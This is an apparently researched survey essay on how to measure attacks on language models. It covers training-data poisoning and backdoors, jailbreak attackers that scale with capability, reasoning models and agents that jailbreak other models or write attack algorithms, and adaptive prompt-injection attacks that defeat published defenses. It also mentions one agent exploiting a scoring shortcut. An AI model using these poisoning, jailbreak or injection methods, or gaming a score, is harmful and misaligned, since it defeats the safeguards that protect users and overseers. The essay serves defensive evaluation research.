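Pandya and colleagues propose that researchers publish results over a range of budgets instead of at one. They consider a defense strong if a large increase in budget raises the attacker's success rate only a little. The success rate should also be low, because a defense that has already failed can have a nearly flat curve too. ASTRA's success rate on Mistral started at 75% and rose by only 7.5 points over the whole range. The choice of range also matters, because a web page can hold far more than 35 tokens of an attacker's text.

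### Poisoned documents as a count and as a share

An attacker can also plant documents on the web, hoping a developer will train a model on them. The attacker often wants to create a backdoor that a secret trigger activates. The attacker's budget is then the number of planted documents, but researchers used to state it as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, then the trigger, then gibberish. They trained each configuration three times,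 for 72 models in all.

To test whether the trigger worked, the researchers measured the perplexity of the models' output, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted a rise of 50 as success. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

Larger models normally train on more text. The usual rule is about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with N parameters trains on about 20N tokens. If the attacker plants k documents of ℓ tokens each, the poisoned share is

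s = kℓ / (20N)

With k fixed, the share falls in proportion to 1/N. With s fixed, the number of documents grows in proportion to N. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives these figures for the smallest and largest models:

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Share made up by 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
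| Documents needed for a 0.1% share | about 7,000 | about 155,000 |

The trend is flat if the attacker's budget is counted in documents, since 250 are enough to poison the model at either size. The larger model looks about 22 times as easy to poison if the budget is counted as a share of the training data, because the same 250 documents are a smaller share of its data. A researcher who assumed that every attack needs 0.1% of the data would instead conclude that the larger model is about 22 times as hard to poison, because 0.1% of its data is more documents.

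"Near-constant" is a fair description, but the test was coarse. The minimum number of documents lies between 100 and 250 at each model size, so it could vary across sizes by a factor of up to 2.5 without the experiment detecting it.

Souly and colleagues argue that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because larger training sets offer more places to plant the same few documents. But they count only documents that reach the training data. Developers filter what they collect from the web, so an attacker may have to post many more. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) developed a method for estimating how much planted text remains after collection and filtering. They conclude that public comment sections are a feasible place to plant text. If developers of larger models filter more strictly, the number of posts needed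 could rise with model size even while the number of documents needed in the training data stays constant.

### Why the count stays constant

The count could stay constant because two opposite effects cancel out. Larger models learn from fewer examples, but their extra clean text might dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues therefore varied the amount of clean data separately. Halving or doubling it made little difference for the two smallest models. They also resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with between 0.1% and 5% poisoned data, this time using a trigger that switched the model from English to German. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

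The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. For a training set of n examples, of which β are poisoned, their fitted formula is

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Under this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 for an 80% success rate, and about 34 out of 100,000. With 100 times as much data, the attacker needs about four more examples. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

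The training settings mattered more than the amount of data. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, cutting the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The 250-document figure therefore applies to one backdoor and one way of training.

It also describes models straight after their initial training. Later training on clean data weakened the language-switching backdoor. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and similar training on Pythia reduced it almost to zero. These examples targeted the exact behavior the attacker had planted, so a developer would have to know about the backdoor to choose them.

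### When size changes but the poison doesn't

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more demanding backdoor, which makes an agent run a command that downloads and executes the attacker's script. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then gave each model the same clean training as an agent. Models of every size therefore saw the same number and the same share of poisoned documents, so the choice of which to measure can't explain any trend.

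The attack worked better on larger models. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing the word "anthropic", at least one of 32 tries succeeded on 13% of prompts for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. With a string of rare characters as the trigger, the rates were 2%, 4% and 10.5%. Hu's team suspects that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. But the models also differed in how much training data they had for their size, with about 170 tokens per parameter for the smallest and only 25 for the largest.

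At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the training data contained about 500,000 poisoned documents, which is also far more than in the earlier work. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500 for the largest model, using the rare-character trigger, the attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts. Yet 2,500 is ten times the 250 documents that were enough to make a 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish. The test at 2,500 used a single training run, and nobody has tried so few documents with the file-path trigger. Still, the constant count found in the earlier work evidently doesn't carry over to every goal, at least after the model has been trained further.

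Clean data can even strengthen an attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) studies fine-tuning in which a student model picks up a trait from examples that a teacher model wrote. Adding clean examples to a fixed number of poisoned ones can make the trait stronger, although the poisoned share falls. This has a limit. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, the strength of the effect can't exceed

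1 / (1 + c/n)

where n is the number of poisoned examples and c is a constant. If n is too small, no amount of clean data brings the trait out. The effect also depends on the kind and amount of data. Unrelated clean data made no difference in two of the experiments, and with only 500 poisoned examples, adding clean ones weakened the trait.

A share is a more natural unit when the attacker wants to make a model worse in general, without a trigger, because the poison then competes with everything the model learns from clean text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matching clean and poisoned models and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase was roughly

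Δ = C ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share. Both C and a grew with model size. The larger C makes a larger model suffer more, but the larger a makes the damage shrink faster as ε falls. If the formula holds at every share, poison does more damage to the larger of two models above some value of ε and more to the smaller one below it.

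## What changes when the attacker becomes more capable?

In many jailbreak tests, the attacker is a language model that writes a request, reads the reply and tries again. A tester can switch to a more capable attacking model while keeping the method, the access and the number of tries the same. The tester can then quantify the attacker's skill, which is otherwise the hardest part of a threat regime to measure.

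Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied this question on a large scale in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. They paired attacking models with 29 target models in more than 600 combinations, using four conversational attacks and up to 25 tries. They measured each model's general ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from law to physics.

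More capable models were better attackers. Averaged over the targets, an attacker's success rate rose almost linearly with its exam score. Against any single target, success followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly while the attacker was much weaker than the target, steeply when the two were comparable, and slowly again as it approached 100%. The average can still look nearly straight because the curves for different targets rise at different points.

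### Measuring the gap

Subtracting one exam score from the other would be a poor measure of the capability gap. Going from 90% to 95% halves a model's errors, while going from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them. Panfilov and colleagues therefore use the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)]

capability gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The gap is zero when the two models score the same and negative when the target scores higher. For each target, the researchers fitted a straight line to the logit of the attack success rate (ASR):

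logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

A straight line in logits becomes an S-curve when success is plotted as a percentage. The median line has a slope k of 1.73 and an intercept b of −0.79. At that slope, doubling the attacker's odds of answering an exam question correctly multiplies its odds of a successful attack by about 3.3.

A target that scores 0.80 has a logit of 1.39, and an attacker that scores 0.62 has a logit of 0.49, so the gap is −0.90. At that gap, the line gives a logit of about −2.3 for the success rate, or about 9%. With an attacker that scores 0.85, the gap is +0.35 and the success rate is about 45%. The attack succeeds about five times as often, although the target, its defenses and the number of tries are the same.

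The same line gives these success rates for other pairings:

| Target's score | Attacker at 0.60 | Attacker at 0.80 | Attacker at 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 31% | 71% | 91% |
| 0.80 | 8% | 31% | 65% |
| 0.90 | 2% | 10% | 31% |

These figures illustrate the fit and are not forecasts. The strongest attacker that Panfilov and colleagues tested scored only 0.62, so the last two columns extrapolate to stronger attackers.

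With the attacker fixed at 0.60, the attack success rate falls from 31% to 2% as the targets improve, and the newer models look much safer. If a developer instead tests each new model with an attacker as capable as the model itself, the success rate is 31% every time, because attack and defense have improved by the same amount. The developer might conclude from the constant rate that nothing has changed, even though the success rate against the oldest model, if people still use it, has risen from 31% to 91%.

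The attack success rate stays level only if the attacker and target improve equally in logits. If the attacker's score rises from 0.62 to 0.72 and the target's from 0.80 to 0.90, both gain ten points, but the target gains more in logits, so the predicted success rate falls from 9% to 5%.

### Does the target's ability protect it?

The fit for a single target can't show whether the target's ability protects it, because the target's score is constant and the line shows only how success varies with the attacker. If a target's ability made no difference, each line could fit just as well, but b would be higher for more capable targets. Evidence that ability protects a target therefore has to come from comparing targets, and it is good only if their lines roughly coincide when plotted against the gap.

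The early Llama models resisted attack much better than their modest exam scores would predict, probably because Meta had trained them heavily to refuse. If refusal training can make a weak model hard to break, then better safety training may explain some of the resistance that seems to come from ability in other models, since developers have tended to improve ability and safety training together.

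The fits were weakest, and the slopes shallow, for o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A shallow slope means that a better attacker gains less. At the median slope, raising the attacker's score from 0.62 to 0.85 multiplies the odds of success by nearly nine, but at half that slope it multiplies them by only three. These four targets may be less sensitive to the attacker's skill, or their slopes may be poorly estimated, because all four are far more capable than the best attacker in the study and it is hard to fit a slope when attacks almost never succeed. Either way, the median line is least reliable for reasoning models, which most resemble the models that companies now deploy. The first version of the paper, from May 2025, was called *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, but the February 2026 revision changed "laws" to "trends", which suits the evidence better.

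The exam is also a rough proxy for an attacker's skill at persuasion and a target's skill at noticing manipulation, since it tests neither directly. Panfilov and colleagues found that successful attackers tended to do well on the social science questions in particular, so two models with the same total score may differ as attackers. A few questions can also change the gap a lot near the top of the scale, where going from 0.95 to 0.98 changes the logit slightly more than going from 0.62 to 0.80.

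Finally, the curve is for up to 25 tries. Within that limit, the attacker at 0.62 has a 9% success rate against the target at 0.80. With 250 tries, its success rate would be at most about 60% if the tries were independent. An attacker would need an exam score of about 0.89 to reach 60% within 25 tries, so extra tries may make up for a large gap in ability.

### Will human attackers become ineffective?

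Panfilov and colleagues infer from the curve that human red-teamers may eventually be unable to break new models, because people's abilities stay roughly fixed while models improve. They give people a score of 0.898, which matches a published estimate of how well human experts would do on MMLU, an easier predecessor of the exam. On the median line, a person with that score would succeed on 64% of requests when the target scores 0.80, 30% when it scores 0.90, 11% at 0.95 and 2% at 0.98.

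The attackers used to produce the curve were all language models, so the forecast assumes that a person with a given exam score attacks as well as a model with the same score, which is doubtful. The figure of 0.898 describes a panel of specialists who each answer questions in their own field. Few individuals would score above 0.50 on an exam that covers subjects from law to physics. For a person at 0.50, the median line predicts a success rate of only 4% against a target at 0.80 and 1% against one at 0.90. Yet people regularly break capable models, so exam scores evidently leave out much of what makes a person good at attacking them. The attackers OpenAI hired succeeded against o1-preview at every level of reasoning, and people also broke the defenses in the red-teaming contest that Nasr and colleagues describe.

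An attacker trained specifically for the task can also be better at attacking than its general ability would suggest. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, Jailbreak-R1, which other researchers had trained to reword requests, succeeded on almost every request against GPT-4.1-mini, though it had 1,000 tries per request. People can also specialize in attacks and share the methods that work.

Some attacks hardly need a capable attacker. The best-of-N attack of Hughes and colleagues only alters the text at random. A program that does this would score no better than chance on MMLU-Pro, and the median line would predict almost no success against a capable target. Yet with enough tries, it jailbroke Claude 3.5 Sonnet on most requests. The curve also leaves out gradient searches, poisoned training data and instructions planted in web pages, any of which a person of ordinary ability can use with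 software that someone else wrote.

The inference is much more plausible if it is limited to people who type requests by hand, with few tries and no help from software. They will probably succeed less often as models improve, provided developers keep up the safety training. The forecast gives no reason to expect the same of someone who uses a capable model to write the attacks, because that attacker's ability isn't fixed.

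### Reasoning models as attackers

In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) tested how well reasoning models can jailbreak other models with almost no human help. They gave four reasoning models written instructions for the attack, and the attackers could plan in reasoning that the targets didn't see. Each attacker held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets for each of 70 harmful requests in seven categories, for a total of 2,520 conversations. Three language models rated each reply for harm from 0 to 5, and only a 5, meaning detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, counted as a success.

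The headline success rate is 97%, but it counts a request as a success if any of the 36 attacker-target pairings succeeded. The rates for single attackers seem to be calculated in a similar way, because their confidence intervals match a sample of 70 requests rather than 630 conversations. If so, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on only 13%. The success rate per conversation must have been lower.

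The differences between attackers don't fit the capability curve well. Qwen3 235B is a large reasoning model with strong general abilities, yet it was by far the worst attacker. Hagendorff and colleagues say this is because it often announced its tactics to the target, against its instructions, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. An exam score can't predict that kind of failure, and a developer or an attacker might correct it with a little extra training.

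Among the targets, the success rates were as follows, with the four attackers taken together:

| Target | Requests broken |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

General ability doesn't explain this order either. Llama 3.1 70B is older and generally weaker than DeepSeek-V3 but was far harder to break, and it resisted attacks about as well as o4-mini, a much more capable model. Claude 4 Sonnet complied with only two of the 70 requests. The developers' safety training probably explains more of these differences than general ability, as with the early Llama models.

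When Hagendorff and colleagues put the 70 requests to the targets directly, without an attacking model, even DeepSeek-V3 gave a fully harmful answer to only three. The attackers clearly made a large difference, but the four of them together also got up to 40 replies per request from each target, compared with one in the direct test. Their strategies were not very original. Most were already in the researchers' instructions, and the attackers relied heavily on flattery and on presenting requests as educational or hypothetical.

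The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because they depend on automatic judges. The judges agreed well on the general level of harm but only moderately by a stricter measure, Cohen's kappa, which averaged 0.52. One of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also an attacker and a target. These problems are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 90% to 3%.

Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each new generation of reasoning models can undo the safety training of earlier ones. This matches the predicted rise from 31% to 91% against an old target in the table above. Their experiment supports part of this prediction, since three of the four attackers succeeded on most of the requests against at least one target. But it wasn't designed to vary the attacker's ability while holding willingness and behavior constant, so it doesn't provide an independent estimate of the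 slope.

### Agents that write attack algorithms

An AI system can also contribute to an attack without ever talking to the target. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that write new white-box search algorithms of the same general type as GCG. The researchers gave each agent a library of more than 30 published methods, their results so far, and a program to test new methods with a fixed amount of computation. The agent then repeated a cycle:

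1. Read the existing methods and their results.
2. Propose a new method and write the code.
3. Test it.
4. Use the results to choose the next change.

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 developed algorithms for getting harmful requests past GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that filters harmful messages. On 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that Claude had not seen, the best published method got 48% past the filter. The best algorithms from two of Claude's runs got 75% and 80% past it. With only 40 requests, the difference between the two runs means little, but both did much better than the published method.

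The second experiment tested whether such algorithms work on unfamiliar models. The agents developed them on three models of about 7 billion parameters, where the goal was only to make the model output ten random tokens. The researchers then used the algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model from a different family that had been trained to ignore planted instructions. The best algorithms by Opus 4.6 and by Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, succeeded in all 50 test cases. The best published method succeeded in 82%, even after automatic tuning of its settings.

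The two agents' algorithms reached 84% and 92% against the 8-billion-parameter version of SecAlign. The researchers allowed ten times as much computation against the 70-billion-parameter version, roughly in proportion to its size. With that budget, the larger model was no harder to break.

The capability curve doesn't describe this kind of attack, because the agent's ability matters only while it designs the algorithm, not at every turn, as it would in a conversation. The algorithm then runs as ordinary software. The researchers released their algorithms, so a beginner with enough computing power can now use attacks that took a capable agent many rounds of work to develop. The attacks require the target's weights, so they don't work directly on models that companies keep on their own servers.

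The agents' general ability was also a poor predictor of their results. GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models available at the time, produced clearly worse algorithms than Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, although its best one still succeeded in 92% of cases against the 70-billion-parameter SecAlign. Early on, GPT-5.5 found an unintended shortcut. The string it could choose was longer than the target text, so it could start the search from a copy of that text. This gave an excellent score on the random-token task without improving the search, and the researchers told it to stop. The ranking of the agents is based on few runs and could easily change.

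Access to earlier research greatly improved the results. *Claudini* measures an algorithm by its loss, which falls as the target model becomes more likely to produce the chosen text. Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 with the full library, but only 2.12 when it started from GCG alone with internet access. Most of the agents' progress came from combining published techniques and adjusting their settings, and *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new kind of algorithm. It treats the results as a lower bound on what research agents can do, partly because each agent had to run a complete attack to test any idea.

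Breaking a particular defense can be harder than improving a general algorithm, because the agent has to understand someone else's code. *Claudini* cites a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues in which agents tried to break 75 defenses for image classifiers. The best agents broke 75% of the defenses written as puzzles but only 21% of the real ones. Agents have improved a great deal since then. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) applies the same kind of automated research to finding vulnerabilities in AI agents already in use.

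## What happens when the attack is redesigned for the defense?

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defenses, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests. Those tests typically used a fixed list of old attacks, or a general-purpose search such as GCG with little compute. Nasr and colleagues instead picked the attack they thought most likely to beat each defense and adapted it to that defense. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

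### One loop, four kinds of attacker

All of the attacks repeat the same four steps:

1. Propose one or more attack texts.
2. Score each text by how close it came to the attacker's goal.
3. Select the most promising ones.
4. Update the pool of texts, or the method of proposing them, and start again.

The team ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradients: the team used GCG against only one defense, because it considers gradient attacks on language models still unreliable.
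- Reinforcement learning: an attacking model sends a text to the defended system, sees the response and a score, and tries again, five times per session. Each test case gets 32 sessions, and a training algorithm adjusts the attacking model's weights to favor what scored well. The attacking model also received the methods section of the paper that described the defense.
- Search: Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites the best texts so far, eight at a time, and another model rates the results from 1 to 10. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.
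- People: more than 500 took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives attack success rates before and after. Blank cells mean that the study gives no earlier figure for that defense.

| Group | Defense | Fixed attack | New attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | | 100% |
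| Training | StruQ | | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 15% to 28% | 90% or more |
| Filter | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Secret | Data Sentinel | Near zero | Over 80% |
| Secret | MELON | 23% | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of its design |

These rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defenses. The Data Sentinel figure, for example, is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted. The 1% also makes the prompting defenses look stronger than they are, because it comes from spotlighting on a model that its developers had already trained to resist prompt injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 28% of the time with spotlighting and 30% without it.

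Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had reported a similar failure six months earlier. They bypassed all eight agent defenses they tested, with attack success rates consistently above 50%.

### Why each group failed

Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols and tells the model to concentrate on it. Like prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, it rests on the idea that planted instructions work by distracting the model from the user. Many of the successful attacks presented the attacker's task as something the model had to do before it could help the user, so a model that concentrated on the user's request still had a reason to obey the attacker. RPO, a defense against jailbreaks, adds a prompt optimized against earlier attacks. It failed against harmful requests in new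 fictional settings.

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. The reinforcement-learning attacker usually beat these models with text that imitated instructions from the system's operator. Nasr and colleagues compare this to image classifiers, which also failed against new attacks after being trained against weak or precomputed ones.

The filters are mostly small language models trained to distinguish ordinary prompts from known attacks. The search used each filter's verdict and confidence score to find planted text that read like a routine office note. From the note alone, a filter can't easily detect that the user never wanted the requested action. A stricter filter would block more legitimate text, and some filters already block a lot of it. With Protect AI or PIGuard, an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared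 with 74% without a defense.

The last group of defenses relies on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the untrusted text. If the detector fails to repeat the key, the text has evidently taken control of it. The attacking model found text that redefined the user's task while still letting the detector repeat the key. Its attempts failed almost completely at first, so a tester who stopped early would have reported that the defense was strong, but they improved suddenly once a few had partly worked.

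MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarize. If the agent takes the same action both times, planted text has probably caused it. A search without any information about MELON still succeeded in 76% of scenarios, because it happened to find texts that worked only in the real run. After the team gave the search a description of how MELON works, the search produced instructions that applied only to the user's real task, and its success rate rose to 95%.

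### People and the search program

The human contest used AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. Contestants wrote the text to plant, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again. They earned more points for shorter attacks. The automated tests included 29 of the contest's scenarios. The automated search succeeded in 69% of these, while contestants as a group succeeded in all of them.

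This comparison favors the people, because up to 500 of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in about 75%, roughly two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The contest is therefore stronger evidence for the value of many different attackers than for the claim that a typical person beats a program. Automated attackers have also improved since 2025.

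### Were the attackers unrealistic?

Few real attackers can retrain a model to beat one defense, so a defense that fails against this kind of attack might still be useful. Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether each defense works, not how hard it is to break. A defense may withstand a weaker attacker only because of that attacker's limits.

On AgentDojo, the search didn't need many queries. In scenarios where it succeeded, it typically took 13 to 110, depending on the model and defense. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Some contestants needed as few as 50.

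The attackers' access is less realistic, because someone who plants text on a web page doesn't normally see the filter's confidence score or the reasoning of the victim's agent. An attacker can get some of this information by buying the same product and practicing on it, but a provider can hide the score. The team also says filters are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

The twelve defenses weren't a random sample either, because the team left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the chosen scenarios, planted text can't change such a plan, so the attack would certainly have failed. These designs suit only some tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

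### More tries or better aim?

The new attackers made many more tries than the fixed attack and also adjusted their texts to the target. The results for models without a defense help separate the effects of these two differences. Each cell shows the success rate of the fixed attack, then the search, in percent.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama-3.3-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30, 100 | 0, 75 | 35, 100 |
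| Spotlighting | 28, 99 | 0, 47 | 28, 99 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21, 95 | 0, 69 | 25, 100 |
| Protect AI | 15, 90 | 0, 81 | 31, 94 |
| PIGuard | 0, 71 | 0, 49 | 1, 61 |
| PromptGuard | 26, 94 | 0, 75 | 35, 99 |
| Model Armor | 28, 90 | 0, 56 | 33, 82 |
| MELON | 0, 89 | 0, 71 | 23, 95 |

The success rate rose about as much without a defense as with one, so much of the increase comes from a stronger general attack rather than from tailoring the attack to the defense. The best evidence on the effect of tailoring comes from MELON, because the team ran the search against the same model with and without knowledge of the defense's design. The search reached a 76% success rate without that knowledge, and having it added 19 points.

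The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, so all eight versions looked equally safe. The search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the version.

The study concludes that prompting defenses add nothing, but in the table that holds only for Gemini and Llama. On GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. With 80 scenarios, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to sampling error alone, though a second run of the search might narrow it. PIGuard lowered the rate on all three models.

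Training also made attacks somewhat harder. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama-3.3-70B, so the two models are the same size and a query takes about the same computation on each. The training cut the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but it cut the search's success rate only from 100% to 96%. The typical number of queries per success rose from 14 to 37, so by that measure the training raised the work factor less than threefold.

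Nasr and colleagues varied the attacker, not model size. The models they tested come from different developers and differ in many ways besides size, so the results can't show whether larger models are harder to break. But they add evidence that a low, flat attack success rate across model sizes may only reflect the use of a fixed attack.

### Fifteen rounds against the same task

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, ran an experiment that separates the effect of learning from the effect of more tries. They wrote 21 scenarios in which a model does a routine job, such as assessing a supplier or deciding whether to accept a conference paper, and an attacker controls part of what it reads. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker kept its earlier texts, the replies and the scores, while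 the defender started each round with no memory. The table shows the percentage of contests the attacker had won by each round.

| Round | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 13.0 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 16.8 |

After one round, the three defenders are practically level. After 15, Gemini has lost about twice as often as Claude, and the overall rate is still rising. The difference between Claude and GPT-5.4 could be chance. (The conference abstract gives slightly higher rates after 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

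A one-round test would also have missed that the defenders have different weaknesses. In larger follow-up tests with 60 contests per defender, attackers got Claude to reveal a previous user's password in 30 contests, compared with 3 for Gemini. They got Gemini to accept a paper based on forged review scores in 26 contests, compared with none for Claude.

To find out whether memory or persistence mattered, Jain and colleagues removed the attacker's memory in three of the scenarios but still gave it 15 tries. The attacker won 13 of 36 contests with memory and none without it. With memory, Claude won 11 of its 18 contests as attacker and GPT-5.4 won two of its 18, so the benefit also depends on the attacker's ability to use what it remembers. An attacker without memory may send much the same text every time, so part of the benefit may come from knowing what it has already tried.

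The successful attacks were quite specific to their targets. When the researchers replayed the texts from 62 successful contests, 67% of replays against the same model worked again, but only 12% of replays against a different model did. This helps explain why a list of attacks that beat one model can make another look safe. Attacks on GPT-5.4 were a big exception, working on Gemini in 26 of 36 replays.

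Some defenses held up against the adaptive attacker. One was a paragraph in the prompt that told the defender to distrust later additions that contradict the original material. With it, the attacker's wins fell from 23 of 90 to none in the two scenarios that depend on fake authority. The paragraph made no difference to password leaks, which don't involve contradictory additions. The attacker had only 15 rounds, and might have found a way around the paragraph with more.

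Giving the defender a memory also helped, cutting the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31% in another set of three scenarios. But memory protects a system only if the attacker can't open a new session, as anyone can with many public chatbots.

### New pop-ups for web agents

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested defenses for agents that browse the web. The attacker shows the agent a pop-up, such as a request to sign in again, with a button that leads to a harmful page or download. Unlike in older tests, the visible text never mentions anything harmful.

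The first attacks used fixed pop-ups. An attacking model then rewrote the text and adjusted the background, using a description of the defense and feedback from up to ten rounds. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was both the agent and the attacking model. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent completed the attacker's task when it saw both a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and links.

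| Defense | Older, explicit pop-ups | New fixed pop-ups | Adapted pop-ups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.1% | 89.3% | |
| WARD-2B (filter) | 0% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard (filter) | 0% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction (checks each action) | 0% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| In-context defense (examples in the prompt) | 36.3% | 90.9% | 95.2% |

Three of the four defenses stopped every older attack. WARD-2B failed almost completely against the new pop-ups, before anyone had adapted them to it. Averaged over all eleven defenses tested on this agent, the fixed pop-ups succeeded in about 81% of runs and the adapted ones in 92%. Most of the attacks' success therefore came from using a new kind of attack the developers hadn't planned for, and adapting the pop-ups added relatively little.

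SnapGuard is the exception. Nearly all of its alarms came from a check on the screenshot's visual complexity, which the plain borders around the fixed pop-ups triggered. Its 15.9% therefore mostly reflected the layout of the test pages. An attacker who can change the background may be able to get past such a check without making the request look more innocent.

The researchers also retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages, after which no attack succeeded. But they report this result only for the fixed pop-ups, so nobody knows how the retrained filter would do against an attacker that adapts to it. The retrained filter also raised false alarms on 77% of harmless pop-ups, up from 1% before retraining.

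Pages adapted to Qwen3-VL-8B usually also worked on two other models. On the agent in the table, they succeeded in 84% of runs with Gemma-4-12B and 95% with Muse-Glimmer-30B. On an agent that sees only screenshots, the order reversed, with 92% for Gemma and 84% for Muse. The larger model was not consistently safer, but two models from different developers are too few to establish a trend with size.

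### Safeguards against retraining

When a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker can retrain the model instead of looking for a prompt that gets past its safeguards. A few steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples can remove ordinary refusal training. Researchers have therefore tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one called TAR and reported that it resisted hundreds of steps of fine-tuning in tests against 26 attackers.

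In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025; first released December 2024) re-tested TAR and an earlier safeguard called RepNoise. They varied the random seed, training software, learning-rate schedule, prompt format and training data. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), summarizing this work in *A Few Steps Further*, report that these changes overturned the original conclusions. None of the changes requires knowing how the safeguard works. If a different random seed is enough to defeat a safeguard, the attacks in the original test may have failed by chance.

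Zloczower and colleagues changed only the length of the attack. They applied six other safeguards to each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each protected model with three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. They did this at three learning rates, for 72 runs in all. A judge scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 (useless to the attacker) to 1.

The model was more harmful at the end than at the start in all 72 runs. The average increase was 0.372, and the smallest was 0.022. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six protected models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected model ended at 0.528. Since the attacker used the same method and data throughout, more training alone cancelled the protection on this model.

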